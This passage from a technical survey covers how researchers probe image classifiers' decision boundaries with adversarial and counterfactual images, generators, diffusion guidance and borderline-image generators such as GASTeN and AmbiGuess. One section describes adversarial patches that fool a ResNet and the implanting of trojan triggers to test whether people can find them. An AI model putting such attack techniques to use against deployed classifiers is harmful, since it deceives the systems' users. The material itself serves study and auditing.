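For the fourth step, suppose the margin is 0.8 at the last image before the flip and −1.2 at the first image after it. If the margin halfway between them is −0.1, the tie lies in the first half. Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses this kind of search between adversarial examples on opposite sides of a boundary, and *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) uses it between inputs and their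 adversarial versions. *ABLE* (2025) instead brackets the boundary by attacking an adversarial example a second time until it returns to its original class.

Halving finds one crossing, though a line can cross a boundary several times. The line can also pass through a third class, where p and r may tie without either having the highest logit. The image at such a tie isn't on a decision boundary, so the program should check that p and r are the two leading classes there. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* also recommends collecting borderline images from both sides, which for dogs and cats means accentuating dogs towards "cat" and cats towards "dog".

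The pixel distance from the seed to the tie is only an upper limit on the photograph's distance from the boundary, and probably a loose one, because the penalty steers the search away from the shortest route. Running *DeepFool* from the same seed would give a tighter limit. Dividing the pixel distance by the *DeepFool* distance would show how much extra change the visible route required. In the illustration with the faint pattern and the change of shape, this ratio is 6. The early-layer distance is also worth recording because the search was designed to keep it small.

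People need to label the accentuated images because a changed prediction can mean different things. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) calls a counterfactual valid if the classifier's decision changes to the target class. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, adds that a counterfactual should have a different true label from the original, while an adversarial example should keep the same one. If people still see a dog where the network now predicts "cat", the image is an adversarial example. If they also see a cat, it is a counterfactual and the network is correct. If they disagree, the image is ambiguous to people too. Visible changes make the last two outcomes more likely, so researchers building a data set of accentuations can't simply copy the labels from the seeds.

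The data set should also include failed searches. With a strong penalty, some searches will stop before the prediction changes, and leaving out their seeds would make the network look easier to fool than it is. Even many successes may cover only a small part of a boundary. *ATLAS-AL* (2026), which searches the latent space of an image generator, reports that several competing methods were good at finding adversarial examples but poor at representing the region they came from. It measures how widely and how evenly the examples are spread, and similar measures would suit accentuations.

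No published study appears to have run this whole procedure. The closest data sets come from neuroscience, and their images show graded levels of activation instead of changes of class. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) used feature accentuation to compare a standard and a robust ResNet-50 as models of the macaque brain. They recorded from sites in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, while a monkey looked at photographs. For each site, they fitted a linear model that predicts its response from a network's activations. On new photographs, the two networks predicted the responses about equally well.

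The researchers then took ten seed photographs and made 11 versions of each, designed to raise or lower a site's response in even steps. They showed these images to the monkey the next day. The average correlation between intended and measured responses was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard network. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version of the experiment with five macaques and ten networks, in which robust networks again gave the most reliable control. Their accentuations looked more like shapes, while those of the other networks looked more like textures.

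The standard network's accentuations were thus a poorer guide to the monkeys' visual responses than its accuracy on ordinary photographs suggested. If the same is true for people, an accentuation from an ordinary classifier could look natural even if its new label comes mainly from textures that matter little to human viewers.

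## Changing predictions through an image generator

Feature accentuation changes an image directly and relies on penalties and random crops to keep the result natural. Other methods leave this to a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers, its internal code, into a picture. The generator has learned from many photographs, so most codes produce pictures that resemble photographs. The program searches over codes instead of pixel values:

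maximise over c: zᵣ(G(c)) − zₚ(G(c)) − λ · d(G(c), x₀)

G(c) is the image the generator produces from the code c, zᵣ and zₚ are the logits of the rival and predicted classes, and d measures the distance from the seed image x₀.

### What the generator adds to the picture

Backpropagation carries the gradient from the logits to the picture, then through the generator to the code. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and the matrix J describes how each pixel value changes with each number in the code, the gradient for the code is Jᵀg. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of g that the generator cannot reproduce. The faint patterns of an ordinary adversarial example are mostly in that part, so the search tends to change colours, shapes and textures that people can see.

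The disadvantage is that a step in the code rarely changes only one feature. Suppose a generator has learned from photographs that birds with yellow beaks usually have dark feathers, and a classifier distinguishes two species by the beak alone. A step that turns the beak yellow will also darken the feathers. The prediction changes because of the beak, but a viewer sees both changes and may attribute the new prediction to the feathers. To find out which change matters, the viewer has to restore the original feathers and classify the picture again.

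### Patches that suggest a link between a feature and a class

People can learn little about a network from a perturbation they cannot describe. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) therefore used an image generator to look for perturbations that people can describe. The generator came from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, the generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from photographs.

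The researchers adjusted activations inside BigGAN until it produced a small square patch that made a ResNet50 predict a chosen class when they inserted it into photographs. In general terms, the search solves this problem:

minimise over δ: average over x, t and l of [ L(A(x, δ, t, l), y) + R ]

δ is the change to the generator's activations, and A is the photograph x with the patch inserted at location l after a random transformation t, such as a blur or a rotation. L is the network's loss for the target class y, and R penalises rough images. The patch covers a sixteenth of the picture. Because the search averages over many photographs, locations and transformations, the patch can't depend on the details of one image.

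The easiest way to make a network predict "fly" might be to draw a fly. To prevent this, the researchers could add terms to R that reward a patch for looking realistic and for resembling some class other than the target. These terms did not fully prevent patches from resembling their target. One patch meant to make the network predict "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, but the crane had some of a pufferfish's colouring and patterning. These features may stand out more when the patch is small.

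Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the method, testing 250 successfully disguised patches from each on 100 photographs per patch. Patches optimised as pixels, without the generator or the disguise terms, were the least effective. When the patch was a natural image of the target class, shrunk to size, the network gave that class an average probability of only 0.0024, so the optimised patches must contain something that influences the network far more than an ordinary picture of the target does.

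The patches also had some effect in the physical world. The researchers printed the ten that worked best out of 100 new patches and photographed each beside nine objects. The target class received an average probability of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the effect varied widely between photographs.

### Testing the link by pasting in a natural image

Patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. This suggests that the network associates coloured balls with flies when a bee is also present. However, a less visible texture inside the circles, which Casper and colleagues call a "hidden motif", might have changed the prediction instead.

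Copy-and-paste tests address this problem. A person looks at the optimised patches, names a natural object with the same visible feature, and pastes a photograph of that object into a photograph of the original class. For the bee, the researchers chose a traffic light. In one picture, the prediction changed from "bee" at 55% to "fly" at 97%. The traffic light has coloured circles but nothing the generator drew, so this result supports the proposed link.

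The researchers demonstrated four such attacks, one of which used blue objects to change the prediction from Indian elephant to African elephant. For each attack, they displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the target's probability rose most. They tried up to ten natural patches for three of the attacks and set no limit for the fourth. These examples show that the mistakes can occur, but not how often.

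The pasted photograph of a traffic light may also hide the bee's stripes, and it adds edges and background as well as circles. Pasting other objects of the same size into the same place would show how much of the effect comes from the circles.

Ordinary feature visualisation would probably have missed the traffic light. When Casper and colleagues visualised the "fly" class on its own, they found little that resembled a traffic light. The patches were more informative here because Casper and colleagues optimised them on photographs of bees, so the search could find a feature that favours "fly" only in combination with a bee.

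When researchers choose the natural object by hand, luck and their own expectations can affect the result. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) automates the choice with a method called SNAFUE. The method first makes synthetic patches with the generator, then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce similar activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. It excludes images for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely classes. From the 300 closest matches, it keeps the ten that most increase the target's probability.

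The team ran SNAFUE on a ResNet-18. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they targeted the five classes the network most often confused it with. They measured a patch's success rate as the share of photographs the network assigned to the target class with the patch, minus the share without it. The table gives the percentage of patches with a success rate of at least 50%.

| Patches | At least 50% successful |
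|---|---|
| 50,000 natural patches, similar classes | 6.9% |
| The best patch from each of 5,000 attacks, similar classes | 19.3% |
| Pieces cut from images of the target class (control) | 10.4% |
| 1,000 natural patches, unrelated classes | 0.1% |

The 6.9% compares with only 10.4% for real pieces of the target class after the same amount of screening, since a small patch seldom outweighs the rest of a photograph. For the unrelated classes, the team tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines. Of the 1,000 patches, 54% worked on at least one photograph, but only one patch worked on at least half of them. Links that hold across a whole class therefore seem largely confined to classes the network already confuses, which are also the classes that share a nearby decision boundary.

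### Can people find an implanted fault?

A copy-and-paste test can confirm a fault suggested by the images, but it can't show how many other faults the images didn't reveal. To measure this, the 2023 team deliberately added faults to a ResNet50. They fine-tuned the network on ImageNet after altering a small fraction of the training images or their labels, which taught it 12 false links between a trigger and a class. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

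| Kind of trigger | Example | Success rate of the four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted patch | a smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Change of style | the texture of elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural object | a fork in the scene makes any image a "cicada" | 30.8% to 42.8% |

The team then applied seven existing methods and two new ones, SNAFUE and a version of the patch method that fine-tunes the generator itself. For each fault, every method produced 100 images, and the team kept the ten with the best optimisation scores. They recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Participants had to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

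No single method helped people find the triggers more than half of the time. Showing the images from all nine methods gave the best results overall, but the advantage was not statistically significant. None of the methods reliably revealed the style changes.

The four best methods were SNAFUE, the two that use generator-based patches, and a feature visualisation of the target class in which a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position. That network isn't trained on photographs, so a generator trained on photographs can help but isn't essential. Feature visualisations with the Fourier parameterisation, which feature accentuation also uses, were among the least helpful. In this test they did not start from a photograph, as accentuation does, so the result is only weak evidence about accentuation.

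Visualising inner neurons associated with the target class helped less than visualising the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a combination of neurons, and that single neurons also respond to many irrelevant features.

Even so, these methods had a harder task than attribution maps, which need an image that already contains the fault. When the team tested 16 attribution methods on images with an inserted trigger, only one consistently located the trigger better than a simple edge detector. That method covers parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes.

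Real faults may be harder to find than implanted ones, because implanting tends to create a strong link between trigger and class, and people looking for an unknown fault don't have a list of eight candidates. But 12 faults and one style of question are a small basis for ranking the methods, so the poor scores don't prove that any of them is useless.

### Moving a representation across the boundary

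Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, changed a classifier's activations rather than adding a patch to a photograph, and used a generator to show what the change looks like. Their classifier was a ResNet-50, and their generator was StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that can produce images of every ImageNet class from a single latent space.

To connect the two networks, they generated 5,000 images for each of several classes. For each image, they recorded the generator's code and the 2,048 activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer, r. They then fitted a linear regression, f, that predicts the code from the activations. When they passed a new generated image through the classifier, the regression and the generator in turn, the resulting image closely resembled the original.

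To move an image from its original class s to a target class t, they looked for a change Δr to the activations:

minimise over Δr: −zₜ(r + Δr) + 0.6 zₛ(r + Δr) − 10 cos(f(r), f(r + Δr))

The first two terms raise the target class's logit and lower the original class's. The third is the cosine similarity between the old and new codes, which keeps the animal recognisably the same. The search stops when the classifier assigns the new picture to the target class, or after 2,000 steps.

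Along the path from a pug to a Chihuahua, the two pictures on either side of the boundary were visually indistinguishable, although the predicted probability changed rapidly between them. The same happened between a Border Collie and a Chihuahua. Standard measures of image similarity changed smoothly across the boundary.

The rapid change probably comes in part from softmax. ResNet-50's logits are linear in r, so the margin between two classes changes at a constant rate when r moves in a straight line. Suppose the margin goes from 20 in favour of "pug" to 20 in favour of "Chihuahua", and the other classes have almost no probability. The probability of "Chihuahua" then rises from 10% to 90% as the margin changes by 4.4, over 11% of the path. A sudden change in probability therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the picture, or even in the activations.

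The similarity between the two pictures is also unsurprising, because nearly identical codes produce nearly identical images. The comparison doesn't show whether a viewer would call both pictures pugs, both Chihuahuas or something in between. Only pictures that looked in between would be ambiguous to people as well as to the network.

The whole path is more informative. Wehrheim and colleagues divided the pictures into parts, such as ears, eyes and legs, and measured how each part changed. As a pug changed into a Chihuahua, its ears grew steadily before and after the boundary, while brightness levelled off after it. As a Border Collie changed into a Chihuahua, its head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary.

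These measurements describe the generator's pictures, which depend on the regression. If large ears and light fur usually occur together in the generated Chihuahuas, the regression may produce both features even when the activations encode only one. A change in the activations can also move the logits without changing the predicted code much, so the change would barely be visible in the picture. The researchers analysed only generated images of similar classes, and the method does not yet work with vision transformers. It therefore can't replace measurements on the photographs in a test set.

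### Classifier-guided diffusion

Many recent methods can start from a real photograph because they use a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to remove noise from images. During training, the model receives images with different amounts of added noise:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t increases. The model learns to predict ε. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

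A classifier can guide this process towards a class y. The rule for combining the two networks follows from Bayes' theorem:

gradient of log p(x | y) = gradient of log p(x) + gradient of log p(y | x)

The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and pushes the image towards natural images, and the second comes from the classifier. This is close to the objective of feature visualisation, except that the regulariser is learned from photographs instead of being a smoothness penalty.

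An ordinary classifier has never seen the noisy images in the middle of this process. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore gave it an estimate of the clean image, which they calculated by subtracting the predicted noise:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

ε̂ is the diffusion model's prediction of the noise. To keep the result close to the original photograph, they added only half of the full sequence of noise before starting to remove it. They also penalised the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. Their diffusion model had learned without class labels, so that it would not contribute its own idea of the target class.

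With an ordinary vision transformer as the classifier, this procedure barely changed how the photograph looked, even when it changed the prediction to the target class. So a generator doesn't always prevent adversarial changes, especially when the search stays close to a photograph. Augustin and colleagues solved this problem by adding a second, robust classifier. At each step they took the robust network's gradient. If it pointed more than 30 degrees away from the ordinary network's gradient, they moved it back to 30 degrees.

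The resulting direction still raises the ordinary network's probability for the target if the step is small enough. But if the two gradients are at right angles, a step of length 1 moves 0.87 along the ordinary gradient and 0.5 along the robust one, so the robust part may supply much of what people see. A visible change can therefore come from the diffusion model, the robust network or the classifier being explained.

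The researchers judged counterfactual images by three criteria: validity (the classifier gives the target class a high probability), closeness (the image differs little from the original) and realism (the image looks natural). They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features for the new images and for real photographs. A lower FID means the two sets are more similar. They also asked 20 people to judge the images. The table compares their method with a search that uses no generator and with Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method they adapted.

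| Measure | Diffusion counterfactuals | Search without a generator | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the target | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| L2 distance from the original | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Change judged meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Image judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Change judged subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

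The diffusion counterfactuals changed the photographs more than the search without a generator did, but people found more of the changes meaningful. Blended Diffusion has the highest rating for realism partly because people could rate an image as realistic even if it didn't show the target class. All these figures come from a robust ResNet-50, which doesn't need the cone, so they don't measure how well the method works on ordinary networks. There, the additional robust network makes the method's pictures harder to interpret.

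### Restricting the change to one region

A realistic picture may still contain too many changes to explain the prediction. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a photograph of a jay that an earlier method turned into a bulbul, another bird. The method altered the head, feathers, branch and even the copyright caption, any of which might have changed the prediction.

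Their own method, RCSB, allows changes only inside a chosen region. It can make one image in which only the jay's head changes and another in which only the body does. If changing the head alone produces the prediction "bulbul", the branch and caption can't be responsible. But the generator may still change the beak, the eyes and the colour of the head together, so the test identifies a region but not necessarily a feature.

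*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a region constraint with a faster kind of generator. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, turns the photograph into a short code. The program mixes this code with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40, and a flow-matching model then moves it back towards a natural image in 20 steps. At each step, the model predicts a direction for the code to move, and the classifier's gradient gives another.

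When the two directions conflict, the program splits the classifier's direction into a part that opposes the generator and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the opposing part. It removes 20% of that part if the cosine of the angle between the two directions is −0.1, and all of it at −0.5 or below. An attribution map, updated at each step, determines where the classifier may change the picture. At the end, the program restores the original pixels everywhere else.

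Zeng and colleagues tested the method on an ordinary ResNet-50 with three pairs of ImageNet classes, in both directions. The flip rate, which measures validity, is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the target class. S³ measures closeness as the similarity in content between the original and the changed image, and higher values mean they are more similar. The table also gives their results for the 2022 diffusion method and for RCSB.

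| Class pair | Method | Flip rate | S³ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrel horse and zebra | 2022 diffusion method | 57.8% | 0.62 | 33.1 |
| | RCSB | 94.7% | 0.88 | 8.0 |
| | CLEAR | 99.9% | 0.96 | 24.3 |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 2022 diffusion method | 98.5% | 0.59 | 46.6 |
| | RCSB | 100% | 0.87 | 23.0 |
| | CLEAR | 100% | 0.98 | 26.7 |
| Cougar and cheetah | 2022 diffusion method | 99.0% | 0.70 | 46.9 |
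| | RCSB | 100% | 0.92 | 17.2 |
| | CLEAR | 100% | 0.96 | 21.6 |

CLEAR improved on the 2022 method in every respect. Its images stayed closer to the originals than RCSB's did, while RCSB's were more realistic as measured by FID. However, restoring original pixels tends to improve both S³ and FID, whether or not the changed region shows what the classifier relies on.

The researchers also used photographs of faces to measure how much the generator changes an image by itself. When they did not restore the pixels at the end, the area outside the editable region differed from the original, with a mean squared error of 0.011. They attribute the difference to the autoencoder. Without the restoration, a viewer could have mistaken these changes for part of the explanation.

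### Realism and faithfulness

Generators are meant to make counterfactual images plausible. Adversarial images lack this plausibility, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026).

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a counterfactual needs to be more than plausible, because it can look convincing without representing how the classifier generally behaves. A classifier's output can have small, accidental dips and bumps even among realistic images, and a search for the nearest change of label may exploit one of them. They consider a counterfactual that correctly reveals a network's reliance on the background more useful than a better-looking one that hides it, even if the first is ugly.

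To address this, they train a second classifier that imitates the first but has a smoother gradient. The search follows this gradient until the original classifier's prediction changes. This favours broad trends over accidental ones, provided the imitation is accurate.

For a face that already lies on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", Bender and colleagues recommend clearly changing one feature, such as the mouth, and leaving the others alone. The resulting image lies well past the boundary, as do the accentuations meant for people to inspect.

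Producing borderline images requires the opposite stopping rule. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stops as soon as the target's probability reaches a chosen threshold, and reduces the classifier's influence as the probability approaches it. With a threshold of 50%, an image at 40% receives a fifth of the guidance that an image near 0% would receive at the same step. When there are only two classes, stopping just past 50% produces an image to which the classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities for both.

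## A collection of borderline digits and clothing images

A borderline image is only one point on a decision boundary, and its features may be accidental. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) generated many such images for each of several small classifiers and looked for recurring features. They used pairs of similar classes from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A two-class classifier needs only one output, C(x), the probability it gives to one of the classes. On the decision boundary, C(x) is 0.5.

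### GASTeN's training loss

The images came from a method introduced in Cunha, Soares and colleagues' *GASTeN* (2023). Instead of searching for a suitable code for every image, GASTeN changes the generator's weights so that random codes produce borderline images more often. Training begins with an ordinary GAN, which learns to produce realistic pictures of the two classes. A second stage adds a term from the classifier to the generator's loss:

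loss = −log D(G(z)) + α · |C(G(z)) − 0.5|

z is a random code, G(z) is the image it produces, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is real. The first term is small for realistic images. The second contains the confusion distance, |C − 0.5|, which is 0 at a tie and 0.5 when the classifier is certain.

Gomes and colleagues set the weight α to 25, which strongly favours uncertainty over realism. Suppose a change to the generator moves the classifier's probability from 0.9 to 0.55 but lowers the discriminator's estimate from 0.5 to 0.01. The confusion term falls from 10 to 1.25 and the realism term rises from 0.7 to 4.6, so the total loss is lower even though the image is now an obvious fake.

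These images have no seed or original label, so they are borderline images but not adversarial examples, and there is no perturbation to measure.

### How many images reached the boundary

Gomes and colleagues tested five pairs: 7 against 1, 8 against 0, 5 against 3, dress against top, and sneaker against sandal. For each pair they trained convolutional networks of three sizes, with 1, 2 or 4 filters for digits and 4, 8 or 16 for clothing. The accuracy of these 15 classifiers ranged from 92.5% to 98.9%.

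They generated 15,000 images for each classifier and kept those with a confusion distance below 0.1, which means a probability between 40% and 60%, or a margin of at most 0.41. The filter removed 86% of the images on average, leaving about 2,100 per classifier. The remaining images were also much less realistic, with an FID 250 points higher on average. The least accurate classifier's images were realistic as a whole, but those near the boundary were not.

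That rise may partly reflect the number of images. According to *GASTeNv2* (Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, 2024), FID needs at least 2,048 images, so some of the 15 filtered collections were probably too small for a reliable score. This team used the original method to generate 10,000 images for a one-filter network that separates 5s from 3s, and 2,620 of them passed the same filter. Those 2,620 images had an FID of 9.2, against 5.8 for the whole collection. The two studies also trained the generator for different lengths of time, which may account for some of the difference.

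*GASTeNv2* restores two convolutional layers that the original method had replaced, and tries a different penalty:

α · [½ log σ² + (C(G(z)) − 0.5)² / (2σ²)]

This is the loss for a Gaussian distribution centred on the boundary, with variance σ². It pulls hardest on images far from 0.5, while the original penalty pulls equally at every distance. Teixeira and colleagues recommend it because the variance sets the generator's tolerance. But σ² isn't really a separate control from α, because it is constant during a run and halving it has the same effect on the gradient as doubling α.

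The table shows how many of 10,000 images passed the filter for 5 against 3, with their FID in brackets where there were enough images.

| Filters in the classifier | Original GASTeN | New layers, original penalty | New layers, Gaussian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,620 (9.2) | 6,756 (20.1) | 6,613 (26.1) |
| 2 | 2,021 | 4,777 (20.4) | 5,482 (28.6) |
| 4 | 1,579 | 4,595 (24.1) | 5,074 (32.2) |

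The new layers more than doubled the yield but made the images somewhat less realistic. They also prevented mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly the same image for every code. Mode collapse had occurred in two runs of the original method on the digit pair 7 and 1.

### Grouping the images

To find recurring features among the images that passed the filter, Gomes and colleagues followed these steps:

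1. Record each image's activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer.
2. Reduce them to between 10 and 60 dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Fit a mixture of 3 to 15 Gaussian distributions, each of which forms a cluster.
4. Pick each cluster's medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others in the cluster.
5. Use an attribution method, GradientSHAP, to estimate how much each pixel of that image contributes to the classifier's output.

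A medoid is always one of the generated images, whereas an average of several leaning sevens would be a blur.

The silhouette score measures how well the clusters separate. If a is an image's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average scores for the 15 classifiers ranged from 0.26 to 0.52. For a single image, a score of 0.26 means that its own cluster is 74% as far away as the next one, and 0.52 means 48%. These scores are modest, even though Gomes and colleagues chose the UMAP and clustering settings to maximise them. The search often ended at 3 or 15 clusters, the limits of the permitted range, which suggests that many collections had no natural number of groups. Smaller collections tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.62 between size and score.

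Even well-separated clusters may not correspond to different reasons for uncertainty. UMAP can split a continuous spread of points into clumps, and a generator that has learned only a few kinds of seven will also produce clusters. Clustering the images the filter rejected would provide a comparison. If they form the same groups, the groups are weak evidence about the boundary.

### The seven's missing stroke

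Gomes and colleagues examined the central images for 7 against 1 with the four-filter network, which had the best silhouette score. The digits leaned at different angles, but all lacked part of the seven's upper section. In the attribution maps, the seven's top corner and middle line supported "7", and pixels in the centre of the image supported "1". The researchers suggest that the missing section is typical of this network's low-confidence region, and that the network has difficulty learning this feature.

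The observation is plausible, but the second conclusion doesn't follow from it. A seven without its top stroke looks much like a one, so a good classifier should be uncertain about it. The network would have a weakness if it were equally uncertain about complete sevens.

The attribution maps are weak evidence about something absent. GradientSHAP compares the image x with reference images x′:

attribution of pixel i = average over x′ and t of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂C/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

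t is a random number between 0 and 1. If the reference is a black image, a missing stroke has the same pixel values as the reference, and its attribution is zero however much the stroke matters. Only references that contain the stroke can reveal its absence. A later poster, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues' *Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, lists a similar problem for explanations based on visual concepts, since low confidence may come from missing features.

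Editing the digits would be a better test. Someone could shorten the top stroke of ordinary sevens a few pixels at a time and record the margin, then erase the same amount of ink from the stem for comparison. If the stroke causes the uncertainty, the margin should fall much faster when the stroke is shortened than when the stem is erased. Drawing the stroke back onto the borderline images should also move them clearly into class 7.

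It would also help to check whether the generator omits part of the stroke in most of its confidently classified sevens too. If it does, the feature isn't specific to the boundary. Because the researchers chose this example for its high silhouette score, they would need to repeat the test on other networks before treating it as typical.

### DeepDIG: bisecting between two classes

DeepDIG, the method in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, starts from real images and keeps their content. It trains an autoencoder, A₁, to reproduce images of class s while making the classifier predict t:

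minimise ‖x − A₁(x)‖² + 0.8 · L(A₁(x), t)

L is the classifier's loss for class t. A second autoencoder changes the results just enough to return the prediction to s. The program then bisects the line between the two outputs until the probabilities of s and t differ by less than 0.0001. Gomes and colleagues' filter allows a difference of up to 0.2.

Bisecting between arbitrary images from two different classes often fails because the line between them enters a third class. DeepDIG's endpoints are close to each other and to the boundary, so the line enters a third class less often. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the search found a tie. The classifiers had ten classes, and the pairs were digits 1 and 2 for MNIST and automobile and bird for CIFAR-10.

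| Classifier | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

The images also look different. Bisecting between random pairs of trousers and pullovers gives a picture containing both. A DeepDIG image made from a 1 still looks like an ordinary 1 to a person, although the network assigns equal probability to 1 and 2. On CIFAR-10 the images lost their colours but still showed recognisable cars and birds.

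A collection of borderline images can also show how convoluted a decision boundary is. The DeepDIG study drew straight lines between random pairs of such images and counted how often the prediction changed along each line. On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, predictions changed about twice as often for the convolutional networks as for the fully connected ones, although the convolutional networks were slightly more accurate.

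### AmbiGuess: images with two plausible labels

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, wanted images that even a perfectly informed person would find ambiguous. They call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being correct, regardless of what any network predicts. Such images are rare in ordinary test sets. The researchers examined the 300 MNIST test images that a classifier was most uncertain about and judged only 18 possibly ambiguous. The rest included invalid digits and clear digits that the network failed to recognise confidently.

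Their method, AmbiGuess, trains an autoencoder on two classes at a time, without using the classifier under test. It arranges the codes of the two classes in separate clusters, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Few training images have codes near (0, 0), so decoding a point there tends to give a picture with features of both classes. Training on only two classes matters because a line from the zeros to the sevens in an ordinary autoencoder's code space may pass through the fours.

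A discriminator, trained along with the autoencoder, estimates how well a code fits each cluster. This gives every image a probabilistic label, such as 55% "3" and 45% "8". For the test sets, Weiss and colleagues kept images whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25. To make the images more varied, they also sampled more often where a small change in the code changes the image a lot.

The researchers produced 20,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 ambiguous test images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They then tested four types of network, trained either on ordinary images alone or on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous ones. The table shows how often the network's top two classes were the intended pair.

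| Data set | Ordinary training images | Mixed training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32% | 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14% | 87% |

The high figures come from networks that were trained on images of the same kind. Weiss and colleagues did this so that unfamiliarity would not cause the uncertainty. But for a network with ordinary training, most of the images are not near the intended boundary, so an image that is ambiguous to people may be far from a network's boundary.

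Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 images from each data set and rejected few of the digits. One failure was an obvious 0 with a barely visible line inside it, which had led the discriminator to classify it partly as a 1. The clothing images mostly looked like two items laid over each other, since few real objects are halfway between a shoe and a bag. The researchers did not test the images with other viewers.

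The ambiguous images made it possible to check whether automatic measures can distinguish them from adversarial examples. For each measure, the table gives the probability that an unusual image scores higher than an ordinary MNIST image, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Ambiguous images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted probabilities | 0.97 | 0.79 |
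| Distance from the predicted class's usual activations | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Error when an autoencoder rebuilds the image | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. High entropy suggests an ambiguous image if the activations are familiar, and an adversarial change if they are unusual. However, these networks were trained on ambiguous images, so the activations from such images were familiar by design. The distinction may be less clear in a network trained without them.

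### From one classifier to many

Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, tried to make GASTeN's images less specific to one network. They replaced the single classifier with the average output of 50 classifiers, which had different architectures and were trained on separate portions of the training data. They call an image universally ambiguous if all the classifiers are uncertain about it. But an average of 0.5 doesn't require this, because 25 outputs of 0 and 25 of 1 also average 0.5. Penalising each classifier's confusion distance would fit the definition better.

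They generated 5,000 images per data set and gave them to two larger networks, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. The largest possible confusion distance is 0.5.

| Classes | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Dress and T-shirt | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Chest X-rays with and without pneumonia | 0.49 | 0.41 |

ConvNeXt gave its preferred digit an average probability of 98% on the images meant to be borderline between 9 and 8. Teixeira and colleagues interpret such results as overconfidence, which is right if the images are ambiguous. But nobody outside the team labelled them, and the team acknowledges that human labels would help. If people mostly agreed with ConvNeXt, its confidence would be justified, and the images would be borderline only for the 50 smaller networks.

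Other work extends the approach to more than two classes. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) describes Mimicry, which uses a style-based GAN and can either aim at a chosen rival class or leave the rival open. The poster by Gomes and colleagues replaces the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and guides it towards a classifier's boundary. With many classes, closeness to a tie needs a new definition, so the poster compares the predicted probabilities p with an ideal tie B:

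distance = Σₖ Bₖ ln(Bₖ / pₖ)

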